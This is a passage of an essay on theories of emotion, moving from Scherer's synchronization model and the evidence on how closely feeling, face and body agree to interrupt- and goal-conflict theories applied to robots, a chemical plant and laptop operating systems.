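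Researchers also have no agreed test of awareness apart from asking. LeDoux and Brown hold that non-verbal behaviour, however intelligent, is generally not enough to demonstrate awareness, because much intelligent processing happens unconsciously. Yet reports can wrongly deny a state or wrongly claim one. One of the experts in The Transmitter mentions the overtired toddler who insists that it isn't bedtime, and Berridge notes that a computer program may soon talk convincingly about enjoying sunsets.

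Berridge accuses LeDoux of a double standard, since nobody can be certain what another adult feels either. LeDoux argues that all healthy people have the same basic kind of brain, so we have better grounds for attributing familiar feelings to other people than to rats. But having weaker grounds for attributing feelings to rats doesn't justify assuming that they have none. Berridge quotes LeDoux as assuming, until someone proves otherwise, that an animal's defensive state is not conscious. Elsewhere, LeDoux (2015) says that his strategy was never meant to deny that animals have feelings. The assumption is cautious as a rule for writing up experiments, but it goes beyond the evidence as a conclusion about rats.

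LeDoux suggests finding the brain mechanisms that produce conscious feelings in people and then looking for them in animals, though he admits that the conclusions would remain speculative. Another problem is that researchers would identify those mechanisms by comparing what people can and can't report, so they might confuse the mechanisms for reporting a feeling with those for having it. A rat without the reporting mechanisms could still feel fear even if it couldn't reflect on it.

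## Human emotion episodes and the synchronization requirement

Scherer's component process model, as described in *What are emotions?* (2005), defines an emotion as an episode in which all or most of an organism's five subsystems change in a synchronized way because the organism has evaluated an event as relevant to its major concerns. The event can be internal, such as a memory. Each subsystem contributes one component of the emotion. Researchers can check whether feeling, face and body change together in people because a person, unlike a rat, can report a feeling while a camera films her face and electrodes record her heartbeat.

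| Component | What it is for | Example in fear |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Evaluating objects and events | Judging that a dog is about to bite |
| Bodily response | Regulating the body | A faster heartbeat |
| Action tendency | Preparing and directing action | An urge to back away |
| Expression | Communicating reactions and intentions | Wide eyes, a shout |
| Feeling | Monitoring the body and its dealings with the environment | Being afraid |

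Scherer argues that these subsystems work independently much of the time. Someone climbing the stairs to bed may have a fast heartbeat, a blank face and no particular feeling. Emotions are special, in his view, because appraisal synchronizes the subsystems. Feeling is only one of the five components, and Scherer thinks William James started a century of confusion by asking what an emotion is when he meant to ask what a feeling is.

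The definition says "all or most", so it does not strictly require a feeling. If a rat appraised a threat and its heartbeat, posture and readiness to act changed together, it would have four of the five components, whether or not it felt anything. Synchronization is therefore a different threshold from LeDoux's.

Scherer argues that the parts of an emotional response have to work together because an important event interrupts whatever the organism is doing, and the response draws on most of its resources. A racing heart, for example, is of little use to an animal that isn't preparing to move. Scherer also requires the response to be short, because sustaining it would exhaust the organism. An emotion that lasts a few minutes can satisfy this condition and still outlast its stimulus, as Anderson and Adolphs require.

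### The appraisal checks

According to *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography*, the model divides appraisal into four main checks that occur in a fixed order. *The role of interest in the transmission of social values* gives Scherer's own version of them as questions, which come down to these:

1. Relevance. Does this event affect me or my group? This check covers whether the event is new, whether it is pleasant in itself, and whether it bears on a current goal.
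2. Implications. What are the consequences? This covers what caused the event, how likely each outcome is, and whether the event helps or hinders a goal.
3. Coping potential. How well can I deal with the consequences?
4. Normative significance. What does the event mean for my view of myself and for social norms?

The checks are often automatic and unconscious, so appraisal need not involve anything like deliberate thought. *Anxiety from a Phylogenetic Perspective* reports Scherer's view that simple forms of the earliest checks are innate and could occur in organisms without a cortex.

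Different answers lead to different emotions. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) describes a survey that asked more than 3,000 working adults how they would react if they overheard two friends at a party saying unpleasant things about them. Anger was the most common reaction (43 per cent), followed by sadness (38 per cent), contempt (24 per cent) and good humour (14 per cent), and people could choose more than one. People's predictions may differ from how they would actually react, but these results suggest that the event alone doesn't determine the emotion.

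### A near miss on the road

Suppose a driver is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and talking to her passenger when a van pulls out 30 metres ahead. She starts to brake hard after one second and stops less than two seconds later, about four metres short of the van. The table follows the five components. The times are illustrative.

| Time | Appraisal | Body | Action tendency | Expression | Feeling |
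|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | Something new is in the way | Muscles tense | Stop talking and look | Eyes widen | None yet |
| 0.5 to 1 s | A crash is likely | Adrenaline starts to rise | Brake | Sharp breath | Alarm |
| 1 to 3 s | There may be room to stop | Heart speeds up | Brake harder, grip the wheel | Lips tighten | Fear |
| 3 to 5 s | The danger is over | Heart still fast | Loosen the grip | Long breath out | Relief |
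| 5 to 15 s | The other driver should have looked | Heart still fast | Sound the horn | Scowl | Anger |
| 1 minute | Nothing more needs doing | Heart slows, hands shake | Drive on | Neutral | Shaken |

The driver goes through fear, relief and anger in 15 seconds. Because of such rapid changes, Scherer thinks the phrase "emotional state" misleadingly suggests something steady. Each new appraisal changes the other components, and they can also change the appraisal. For example, when the driver notices her hands shaking, she may decide that the van came closer than she had thought.

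When a person moves quickly through three emotions, her heart can stay equally fast in all of them, because it can't slow down as quickly as she can change her mind. In a chapter of *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines* (2010), Scherer points out that bodily arousal is sluggish, so nobody can turn an emotion on or off like an electric light. The components of an emotion therefore synchronize by responding to the same appraisals, each at its own speed, rather than by all changing at the same instant.

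### Moods, reflexes and thermostats

Scherer introduced synchronization to distinguish emotions from other things that people call emotions, not to exclude appliances. He borrowed his method from the linguist Charles Hockett, who had compared human language with animal communication feature by feature. Scherer rates synchronization as very high in practical emotions such as fear and anger, fairly high in aesthetic emotions, low in moods, and very low in preferences and attitudes. He counts love as an attitude, though thinking about or meeting a loved person can set off strong emotions. A gloomy week counts as a mood because the subsystems continue to operate separately. Scherer offers these ratings as assumptions for defining the terms, so they aren't evidence that moods lack synchronization.

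The knee-jerk reflex fails for a simpler reason, since it involves one movement and no appraisal of what the tap means.

In one sense, a thermostat's parts are perfectly synchronized. The coil, switch and furnace change together, and the correlations between them would be higher than any measured in people. But these parts never work separately, so no event can bring them into coordination. To exclude the thermostat, the requirement must be that subsystems which usually work independently become coordinated for a time. This distinction is reasonable, and one can draw it without first deciding whether thermostats have emotions.

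### How closely do feeling, face and body agree?

In their review of the evidence, *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) recommend following each person over time, because comparisons between people can be misleading. A person with a more expressive face may smile more than someone who is more amused, which would hide the fact that both smile most when they are most amused.

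In the studies that Mauss and colleagues consider best, people watch films or have a conversation and turn a dial to rate their feelings second by second. Researchers then correlate the ratings with facial movements or with bodily measures such as sweating, and allow one to lag behind the other by several seconds. Mauss and colleagues found only nine such studies, with 56 to 186 participants each. They also list results from studies with simpler methods, some of which appear below.

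| Task | Measures compared | Correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| 61 women looked at 35 jokes and cartoons | Funniness and smiling | 0.71 |
| 37 women looked at unpleasant pictures | Feeling and a combined bodily measure | 0.53 |
| 35 students took a quiz with surprising answers | Surprise and facial signs of surprise | 0.46 |
| 37 women looked at unpleasant pictures | Feeling and activity in a frowning muscle | 0.43 |
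| 60 people imagined emotional situations | Sadness and activity in a frowning muscle | 0.24 |
| 60 people imagined emotional situations | Happiness and activity in a smiling muscle | 0.19 |

The psychologist Rainer Reisenzein had students answer 45 quiz questions on a computer and rate how much each solution surprised them, while coders looked for raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an open mouth. Reported surprise correlated with these facial expressions at 0.46, so it accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in them.

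A simple model in which surprise and expression both follow bell curves illustrates how loose this connection is. With a correlation of 0.46, a person's face would show less surprise than usual in 35 per cent of the moments when she felt more surprise than usual. If her heart rate were correlated with both to the same degree, her facial expression and heart rate would both be above average in only 48 per cent of those moments, compared with 25 per cent if the three were unrelated.

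The intensity of the students' surprise made no difference to how well their faces matched it. If a single mechanism drove all the parts of an emotion, we might expect them to agree better as the emotion became stronger, because the mechanism would be driving all of them harder.

Some of the higher correlations in this field partly reflect how researchers calculate them. Mauss and colleagues include a 2023 study by Saito and others in which people watched films chosen to be angering, sad, neutral, contented or amusing. The team compared rated arousal with skin conductance, a measure of sweating, and took the highest correlation within a ten-second lag in either direction. The averages for the five films lay between −0.08 and 0.20 when the team kept the plus and minus signs, and between 0.44 and 0.62 when it ignored them. With the signs ignored, the neutral film averaged 0.60, higher than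 three of the four emotional films.

Chance can produce figures of this size. If two unrelated signals drift so slowly that a film provides only ten independent readings of each, their correlation will average about 0.27, ignoring its sign. Choosing the largest of three independent attempts raises that average to about 0.44. Mauss and colleagues therefore advise researchers to compare their results with those from neutral films, or from random pairings of one person's feelings with another's bodily responses.

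Saito's results for the face are more encouraging. The correlation between pleasant feeling and activity in the frowning muscle was −0.33 during the angering film, so people tended to frown more as they felt worse, but it was only −0.07 during the sad film and −0.06 during the neutral one.

More recent work gives a similar picture:

- *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* (2025) found no significant correlation between what people reported and their physiological measurements, although people who reported more anger also reported more arousal.
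- *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026) cites an experiment in which sad films made people report more sadness without making their faces look sadder.
- *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* (2024) suggests that older people's faces may match their feelings less closely because they have become better at coping. They also tend to report higher wellbeing than younger people, which is awkward for theorists who think close agreement is good for people.
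- *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* (2026) notes that the evidence for consistent differences between particular emotions is limited and mixed.

Mauss and colleagues argue that feeling, behaviour and physiology are loosely coupled, and that how loosely depends on the person, the situation and the pair of measures compared. Scherer's theory allows for some looseness, but most of these results would be hard to describe as massive mobilization. Watching a film in a laboratory may not matter enough to people to produce that response. A near miss on the road might, but researchers cannot ethically stage one.

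### A factory that synchronizes better than people

A chemical plant with a gas detector can have subsystems that match Scherer's five functions. A safety computer evaluates the readings, a ventilation system regulates the air, conveyors and valves carry out the work, sirens and lights communicate with the staff, and a control room display monitors the whole plant. On a normal day these subsystems work independently, since the ventilation depends on the weather and the conveyors depend on orders. When the detector registers a leak, the fans speed up, the conveyors stop, the valves close, the siren sounds and the display turns red, all within a second.

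Scherer's definition requires a system's parts to become coupled only when something important happens. The factory's parts do this, whereas the thermostat's were always coupled. The factory also meets more of the definition than the building with an alarm level, which had no counterpart to some of Scherer's components.

No fixed level of synchronization would admit Reisenzein's surprised students and exclude the factory, because the factory is better synchronized than they are. A threshold correlation of 0.9 would exclude the students' surprise and most other emotions that psychologists have measured, but the factory would still pass. A threshold of 0.4 would admit both the students and the factory.

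Scherer rates synchronization by degree, so he doesn't have to deny that a student with a still face is surprised. But the factory would still score higher than the student. A low score can also result from hiding an emotion rather than feeling it less. In the experiments with unpleasant pictures, feeling, face and body agreed less when the experimenters told people to suppress their reactions. Someone who hides her fear at a job interview may be as frightened as someone who shows it.

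### Coordination directed by appraisal

A better reply is that the cause of the synchronization matters more than the amount. In *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, Scarantino (2015) summarizes Scherer's theory as the claim that an emotion occurs when appraisal results cause the response systems to synchronize adaptively.

This excludes some well-synchronized machines. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss watchmakers Pierre and Henri-Louis Jacquet-Droz built a mechanical woman who played the harmonium, moved her head and eyes, and appeared to breathe in time with the feeling of the music. Clockwork coordinated these movements. Nothing had happened that mattered to her, and she would have performed the same way regardless of what was happening around her.

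The factory is harder to exclude, because its response does depend on evaluating an event. Arguably it checks only for relevance, by comparing the amount of gas with a limit, but an engineer could make the safety computer also estimate how quickly the gas will reach a dangerous level (implications) and whether the fans can clear it in time (coping potential). The computer would then ventilate the plant if they can and evacuate it if they can't. It would still lack the check on norms and self-concept, which flies and worms presumably lack too. If the theorist requires richer appraisal than this, that requirement excludes the factory, and synchronization adds little.

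Directed coordination does help explain the low correlations. Adolphs describes how the periaqueductal grey, the brain region that controls freezing in rats, organizes several defences, including active defence with a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, and freezing with a slower heartbeat and lower blood pressure, each produced by a different part. Suppose the most serious threats an animal meets raise its heart rate by 30 beats per minute when it runs and lower it by 30 when it freezes. If it runs and freezes equally often, the correlation between threat and heart rate is zero, even though every response is well coordinated. Similarly, an angry employee who smiles at her manager may have judged both that the manager has insulted her and that she needs the job.

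A researcher can describe almost any combination of responses as coordinated after seeing it, so they have to predict the combination from the appraisal beforehand. For example, how close mice are to a safe hiding place influences whether they run or freeze when a threat approaches. An experimenter could give people more or less control over an unpleasant event and predict how their facial expressions, heart activity and behaviour would each change. Scherer and Moors report that most studies have examined only two components at a time, so researchers have rarely tested the whole pattern the theory predicts.

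### Are the components parts or effects?

Anderson and Adolphs agree with Scherer that emotions involve highly coordinated changes in behaviour, body and brain, but they think the emotion is the central state that causes these changes, while Scherer thinks it consists of them. On their view, an emotion can occur without one of its usual effects, so a paralysed patient who can't flee or scream could still be fully afraid.

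Their view also makes modest correlations less surprising, because two responses can correlate weakly even if one state causes both, as reports of fear and bodily responses can. In the simple linear model described earlier, a central state of surprise that correlated at 0.68 with both the students' reports and their facial expressions would produce Reisenzein's figure of 0.46, although other arrangements could produce it too.

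Mauss and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an example from the psychologist James Coan, in which a bear charges at someone in the wilderness. On one account, the bear activates fear, which then causes running, a racing heart and a terrified feeling. On the other, the bear presents several problems, and the brain solves each of them. The person has to get away, the muscles need more blood, and the event is worth remembering. In that case, the responses occur together because the problems do. Someone who is afraid of bears and sees one in a zoo may feel afraid without preparing to run, since there is nothing to run from. A defender of the central state would have to say that it is active at the zoo but at a lower level.

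Both accounts predict some agreement among feeling, face and body, so measuring more correlations won't decide between them. Anderson and Adolphs blame part of the dispute on psychology's reliance on observation. Their test, which is to disturb the suspected state, would be more informative here. If the brain solves each problem separately, a single intervention should change several components at once only if it also changes how the brain perceives the situation.

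If the components are treated as effects of an emotion, their synchronization is evidence for the emotion rather than a condition for having one. Adolphs instead requires an architecture with fan-in and fan-out, which the crayfish's escape reflex lacks. In rodents, the superior colliculus accumulates the sights and sounds of an approaching predator into a general threat signal. The periaqueductal grey uses this signal to select a defence and adjust breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and movement to suit it. Some of these outputs are inhibitory, such as stopping all visible movement, which an observer might mistake for a lack of response.

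Adolphs does not think coordination alone is enough for an emotion. A zebrafish larva's behaviour when hunting single-celled organisms is coordinated and persistent, but he denies that it is an emotion because the circuit detects a few fixed visual cues and turns them fairly directly into swimming. He also excludes startle as too undifferentiated, hunger because it isn't about anything in the environment, and moods because they aren't brief. His objection to the larva's circuit would also exclude a factory whose gas detector directly triggers all its equipment. It would less easily exclude a factory that combined gas, heat and pressure into a single estimate of explosion risk and controlled all its equipment from that.

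### Barrett's case against fixed patterns

Barrett doubts that any pattern of responses identifies an emotion. In a dialogue with Adolphs (Adolphs and colleagues), she says that the same changes in heart rate and blood pressure occur in many different emotional states. Mauss and colleagues give similar examples from behavior. An angry person may hit someone, yell at a bystander, brood in silence, try to leave or smile in a conciliatory way, and a smile can accompany happiness, nervousness, anger or politeness. Barrett adds that anger can also serve different purposes, such as removing an obstacle, winning a negotiation or appearing powerful.

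She has a similar doubt about brain activity. In one experiment she cites, neurons in a rat's amygdala fired more when the rat started looking for food and also when a threat made it stop. They also fired in control tasks with neither food nor threat, because their activity tracked the rat's speed. A researcher who had tested only the threat might have mistaken them for fear neurons.

This evidence is a serious problem for theories that give each emotion its own bodily signature. It is less of a problem for Scherer, who expects the responses to vary with the appraisals and treats naming the emotion as an optional last step. The driver's heart beat fast during her fear, relief and anger, so her heart rate couldn't show which emotion she had. The components could still have been synchronized in all three, and that synchronization could be a sign that she was having an emotion without showing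 which one.

A related argument by the psychologist James Russell is a bigger problem for Scherer. Russell argues that the components occur alone, in pairs and in larger groups, occasionally forming the full set by chance, and that observers then pick out the full sets as typical emotions because they match the popular idea of one. If he is right, synchronization seems essential only because theorists begin with examples that have it. Researchers could test this by recording people at random moments of daily life, without first asking whether they were emotional. Scherer's theory predicts that the components will synchronize more often after events that matter to the person than at other times. Russell could accept a small effect, since important events often call for several responses at once, but a strong and regular one would count against his view.

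Barrett's own account emphasizes prediction. A brain groups the present situation with similar past ones and uses them to plan movements and prepare the body before the need arises. Children learn some of these groupings from words. A parent may say that a child is scared when she cries, clings, hides or hits, and the child learns to treat these behaviours as alike. Adolphs asks on what basis Barrett would call similarly varied cases anger, and she replies that human judgements of similarity make them anger, much as agreement among people makes pieces of paper into money.

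On this account, the factory has no emotion when its alarm goes off because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't draw on past events. An engineer could change that by having the safety computer compare each day's readings with records of past leaks and start the fans when the readings resemble one. Barrett would probably reply that the computer only matches physical features, whereas people can group events that have nothing in common except their purpose. But she says a fly's brain may also group events by their physical features, and she is willing to call the result a concept.

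## Robots and programs with competing goals

Several theorists, many of them from the early years of artificial intelligence, argue that emotions exist because of conflicts between goals. An animal may be hungry, tired and close to a predator, but it can't eat, sleep and run at the same time. The chemical plant's safety computer doesn't face this problem, because it deals with one kind of emergency and can do everything it needs to do at once. A thermostat fails this threshold because it has only one goal.

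### An interrupt for urgent needs

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) responded to the psychologist Ulric Neisser's criticism that human thinking involves feelings and serves many motives at once, while computer programs had no feelings and seemed to pursue a single goal.

1. The brain can do only a few things at a time. Attention has a narrow span, and even a system with many parts working in parallel needs something to coordinate them, which has to work through its tasks in order.
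2. Such a system can still serve many needs, by putting them in a queue or giving each a regular turn.
3. Queues fail when a need can't wait. An antelope can't finish grazing before it deals with a lion.
4. The system therefore needs an interrupt. Some process must watch for urgent needs while the main activity continues, and it must be able to set that activity aside.

Simon identifies emotion with this interrupt mechanism. Sudden events, bodily needs and memories can trigger it. In people it also arouses the body, and he assumes this arousal produces the feeling.

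His case for emotion depends on deadlines and surprises, and having several goals is not enough. He says a serial system can respond to many needs without any special mechanism for emotion, as long as those needs take up a small part of its time and arise early enough to be met. For example, an animal that can survive ten hours without food and may need four hours to find some must become hungry within six hours of its last meal. If it does, and nothing attacks it, a queue is enough to manage its needs.

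A modern robot may have enough processors to plan a route and monitor its battery at the same time, but its goals can still conflict because it can't drive north and south at once.

Simon also predicts from the theory that emotion should decline with practice. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With more skill, the cyclist combines the two tasks, and both the interruptions and the signs of emotion become rarer. This fits everyday experience, which is most of the evidence he gives. The theory fits fear and alarm better than sadness, which seldom calls for quick action. Simon concedes that it probably doesn't explain the emotion of listening to music. It also doesn't easily exclude hunger, since a strong enough drive interrupts in the same way as a threat.

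The psychologist Masanao Toda approached the problem in 1962 by imagining a robot alone on a distant planet. Its job is to collect uranium ore, and its only fuel is wild fungus. Moving uses energy, so the robot must keep choosing between collecting ore and looking for fuel. Toda later proposed that such a creature needs built-in routines, which he called "urges". A particular type of situation triggers each urge, which then determines what the creature attends to and does next. His urges include hunger as well as fear and anger, so he avoids the problem by not separating emotions from bodily needs.

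### A delivery robot with three goals

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel within 60 minutes. The route takes 48 minutes to drive and has chargers all along it. The robot gives each of its three goals an urgency score. A new goal interrupts the current one only if its urgency is at least 50 (the interrupt threshold) and exceeds the current goal's urgency by more than 10 (the switching margin). When the robot completes a goal, it takes up the most urgent remaining goal.

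The urgency of the delivery starts at 30 and rises by 0.5 a minute. The urgency of charging starts at 0, rises by 1.5 for every minute of driving and falls by 3 for every minute on a charger. The urgency of cooling the motor stays at 10 on level ground, rises by 8 a minute on a steep ramp that the robot reaches at minute 20, and falls by 12 a minute when the robot stands still. The road after the ramp is flat.

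| Minute | Delivery | Charging | Cooling | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 10 | Sets off |
| 25 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 50 | Drives on, since cooling leads by only 7.5 |
| 26 | 43 | 39 | 58 | Stops to cool the motor |
| 30 | 45 | 39 | 10 | Finishes cooling and drives on |
| 47 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 10 | Stops to charge |
| 54 | 57 | 43.5 | 10 | Leaves the charger and drives on |
| 59 | 59.5 | 51 | 10 | Delivers the parcel |

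The robot has three interrupts, at minutes 26, 47 and 54. At minute 30 it had finished cooling and took the next goal in the queue, so that change is not an interrupt.

Without the threshold of 50, the delivery would have interrupted the cooling at minute 29, before the motor had fully cooled. If someone removed the switching cost at minute 30, the robot would connect to or leave a charger eight times between minutes 38 and 56, because the delivery would become more urgent during each short charge and charging would become more urgent during each short drive. Each of these changes would waste time on a real robot.

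If Simon is right that the interrupt is emotion, this robot has an emotion three times in an hour, though it only compares three numbers once a minute. It also copes well, which is a reason to doubt that the interrupts are emotional.

### When the interrupts won't stop

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) look for emotion in the interference between motives. The real or imagined fulfilment or violation of one motive can disturb processes that other motives started. For example, a humiliating argument violates one of a student's motives and disrupts the essay they are trying to write the next day.

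Sloman (1990) restates the argument in *Emotions*, a short message to an online discussion group. An intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it can't predict, needs certain mechanisms to manage those motives. These mechanisms are "INCIDENTALLY" capable of producing emotional states. Emotions would therefore be a by-product of designing a robot that could cope, and engineers would not have to add them separately.

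In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) give each new motive an "insistence", a quick and rough measure of how important and urgent it is. A filter admits only motives whose insistence exceeds a threshold, which protects the agent's limited capacity for thought. The threshold can vary, so a robot might raise it while crossing a busy road. The measure has to be rough because working out exactly how much a motive matters would use up that capacity.

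A rough measure can be wrong, and then control breaks down. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, call the result perturbance, which they define as a partial or total loss of control of attention. As a simple version, suppose the delivery robot's motor is cool, but a damaged sensor reports an urgency of 75 for one minute in every three. The robot stops, a second sensor finds nothing wrong, and a supervising program orders the robot to ignore the alarm. But the filter uses only the urgency score, so the alarm gets through again two minutes later. Even if the robot never needs to charge, a 48-minute journey takes more than 70 minutes. Raising the threshold to 80 would block the false alarm, but also any genuine alarm that scored 75.

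Simon describes a related failure, in which a persistent stimulus keeps interrupting the response it triggered. If the motor really is hot and the robot needs four minutes to plan a route to shade, an alarm that restarts the planning every three minutes will prevent the robot from ever getting there.

These two theories therefore disagree about when the robot is emotional. If emotion is the interrupt, the smooth changes of goal at minutes 26, 47 and 54 are emotions, but they involve no perturbance. On Sloman's view, the false alarm that supervision can't suppress is a much better candidate for an emotion. Perturbance also resembles ordinary experiences such as grief, infatuation and worry, in which people can't stop thinking about something even when they want to.

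Whether emotions are useful depends on whether the word refers to the mechanism that schedules competing motives or to states in which scheduling fails. Beaudoin, in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, quotes a commentary by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who took the message of the 1996 paper to be that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system with conflicting motives. Scheduling may well be essential, but a state in which it fails is a harmful by-product of the mechanism, as integral windup is of integral control. Adolphs and Andler, who count only functions with a history of evolution, learning or engineering, would find it hard to call such a by-product an emotion unless it had acquired some use of its own.

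### Signals at the junctures of plans

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, build on Simon's theory but try to explain why an emotion continues after the interruption. They describe the mind as a collection of modules, which are fairly independent processors, each with its own goal. Modules can get stuck, for example when two are waiting for each other. One solution is a hierarchy in which something like a computer's operating system calls on the modules below it.

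Two kinds of signal pass through this hierarchy. Some have content, such as a command or a description of the world, which a module has to interpret. Emotion signals, which have no content, spread like hormones through the whole system and put it into one of a few modes. Each mode turns some modules on and others off, and lasts until the system has dealt with the new priority or given it up. This is quicker than having the top level work out what every module should do.

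In this theory, an emotion is based on such a mode. It begins at a juncture in a plan, typically when the system changes its estimate of the plan's chance of success. Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose five basic types.

| Emotion | What happens to the plan | What the mode favours |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Subgoals are being achieved | Continuing, with small changes |
| Sadness | A major plan fails, or an active goal is lost | Doing nothing, or looking for a new plan |
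| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stopping, watching, escaping |
| Anger | Something blocks an active plan | Trying harder, or attacking |
| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerning taste | Rejecting it, or withdrawing |

This covers sadness and happiness, which a pure interrupt theory handles badly. It also excludes hunger and pain, which may lead to an emotion but are not emotions themselves. An expert programmer who finds a bug usually knows what sort of repair it needs, so the difficulty doesn't spread to other goals and the work can remain enjoyable. A novice facing an unresponsive computer may not know whether it is waiting, whether the next key will make things worse, or whether learning the system is worth the effort. The difficulty then affects several goals at once, and anxiety or anger follows.

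The delivery robot is more like the expert, because its alarms change what it does next but not how the rest of it works. It would be much closer to having an emotion mode if, when its estimated arrival time slipped past the deadline, one signal made it brake later, scan less often for obstacles, refuse new jobs and look for short cuts until it was back on schedule. This would also be global modulation, which the bees showed only to a small degree.

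Oatley and Johnson-Laird add that the mode is necessary but not sufficient for a full emotion. In adults, a full emotion typically also includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened, and the top level needs a model of the whole system, including itself. A theorist using their account as a threshold would have to say whether a system needs only the mode, which takes much less machinery, or the self-model as well.

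### Present needs and remembered episodes

Borotschnig, whose paper first appeared in May 2025, turns this tradition into a list. He labels his eight components A1 to A8 and offers them as demarcation criteria. Applied to a more elaborate delivery robot, they come to this:

- **A1, hierarchy.** The robot sorts endless sensory detail into categories such as "steep ramp, hot day", and chooses a general policy such as "avoid" before choosing an action.
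- **A2, needs.** A low battery or a hot motor generates urgency and a positive or negative signal, and perhaps an initial preference for some policy.
- **A3, emotional memory.** The robot looks up past episodes in the same or a similar category and retrieves how good or bad they were, with a hint about what to do.
- **A4, integration.** The signals from needs and memory combine into one state, which also settles conflicts between policies.
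- **A5, instantiation.** "Avoid" becomes "turn left and take the long way round".
- **A6, execution.** The robot does this and observes the result.
- **A7, reappraisal.** It judges the result, for instance by whether its needs are now better satisfied.
- **A8, storage.** It saves the category, the emotional signals, the policy and the degree of success as a new episode.

The two sources of emotion, A2 and A3, can give different values. Suppose the robot arrives at the ramp with a full battery and a cool motor. On a scale from −1 to 1, its needs contribute 0. But it has overheated on ramps before, and those memories contribute −0.6. With equal weights, the combined state is −0.3. If the robot avoids anything below −0.2, it takes the long way round. The first delivery robot would have climbed the ramp and stopped at minute 26, as it did the last time.

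The robot retrieves only what Borotschnig calls a "hunch", which is the emotional signal and the preference for a policy without any details of the episodes they came from. This matters because people with severe amnesia can't consciously recall new episodes but still get frightened, so they would be an obvious counterexample to A8 if it required conscious recall. In a case published in 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand while greeting an amnesic patient. She later refused to shake his hand but couldn't remember why, which suggests she had the kind of hunch A8 requires. But a person who kept no trace of any episode would fail A8, and it seems wrong to say that such a person couldn't be afraid of a falling tree.

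Borotschnig wants to find out whether a system can have emotion-like control without the features that major theories connect with consciousness, so he adds four design restrictions. The system must have no shared workspace in which any part can reuse any content, no representation of its own internal states, no running summary of its own life, and no learning that optimizes several modules together. He presents an architecture that meets A1 to A8 under all four restrictions, but he doesn't claim that this proves the architecture is unconscious.

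Oatley and Johnson-Laird's emotion signals could satisfy the first restriction because they carry no content, even though they reach every module. The self-model in their theory would violate the second, as would the self-monitoring that Sloman thinks a system needs to feel its emotions rather than just have them.

| Theorist | What an emotion is | What the system needs | Does the first delivery robot have one? |
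|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | An interrupt for an urgent need | Several goals, limited capacity, deadlines, a watch for urgent needs | Yes, three times |
| Toda | An urge that sets priorities | Limited energy and built-in responses to types of situation | Probably |
| Sloman | A disturbance of one motive's processes by another | Many motives, limited resources, a filter that can fail | Only with something like the faulty sensor |
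| Oatley and Johnson-Laird | A system-wide mode that begins at a juncture in a plan | Many modules, plans, and a signal that reaches them all | No |
| Borotschnig | A joint signal from needs and memory that biases policy | A1 to A8 | No, since it has no emotional memory |

### Kismet and its critics

Cynthia Breazeal developed Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable ears, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. It had drives for company, play and rest, which could not all be satisfied at once. *Genes, affect, and reason* (Moss, 2016) describes the design that Breazeal and Rodney Brooks set out, in which one system interprets the world and another judges whether events are good or bad for the robot, directing its attention and helping it set priorities. Kismet's version of disgust signals that it rejects an unwanted stimulus. If someone came too close, Kismet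 drew back, and Breazeal reported that people tended to move away in response.

That result shows that the signals work on people, but not that the emotion system helped Kismet manage competing goals. Testing that would require running the same robot with the system on and off. Artificial hormones are better suited to such a comparison because an experimenter can remove the hormone and leave the rest of the design alone. In *Agents that Want and Like* (2005), an AISB symposium volume, Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero published a paper on using hormones to alter what an agent perceives while its motivations compete to select its next action. Such a hormone resembles Oatley and Johnson-Laird's emotion signal more than it resembles an interrupt.

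*Analysis of a model of emotions*, which examines an emotion program called ACRES, argues that such a system should have more than one concern, or goal.

Moss thinks that none of this produces real emotion. A robot may "worry" about a low battery, but most human social emotions come from courtship, sex, status and raising children, and they can work against the individual. Female salmon, for example, exhaust themselves to death in order to spawn. A robot has only a few narrow goals that a programmer picked. A robot minding a playground can tell a child to stop running, but it doesn't understand, as a parent does, why running is worth a grazed knee.

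This is a good argument that robots will not have human emotions. It is weaker against robot emotions in general, because it concerns what the goals are about, while the theories here concern what happens when goals conflict. Moss accepts that artificial emotions are possible and denies only that the goals and values involved would be like ours. Sloman, by contrast, says that nausea and being startled need a body or a simulation of one, but that a nearly disembodied intelligence could be excited about a mathematical discovery and sad when it failed. That would apply to a language model only if it had goals that could succeed, fail and compete.

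### The operating system on a laptop

Oatley and Johnson-Laird use an operating system as a metaphor for the top of the mind, which raises the question of whether a real one has emotions. A laptop's operating system shares the processor among dozens of programs, using queues and time slots like those in Simon's second step. When a key is pressed or data arrives from the network, a hardware signal interrupts the running program. The system saves the program's place, handles the signal and resumes the program. It can block less important interrupts while it handles a more important one, much as an insistence filter does. It can also lose control if a faulty network card sends interrupts so quickly that the computer does nothing except respond to them.

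The laptop therefore meets the basic requirement of competing goals and an interrupt, and it passably imitates perturbance, but few people would call it anxious. It resembles Simon's account because he was borrowing from computing. He mentions EPAM, a program that modelled how people memorize lists of syllables and could already interrupt its learning to attend to the next syllable. However, he was trying to explain human behaviour and never proposed that an interrupt makes any program emotional.

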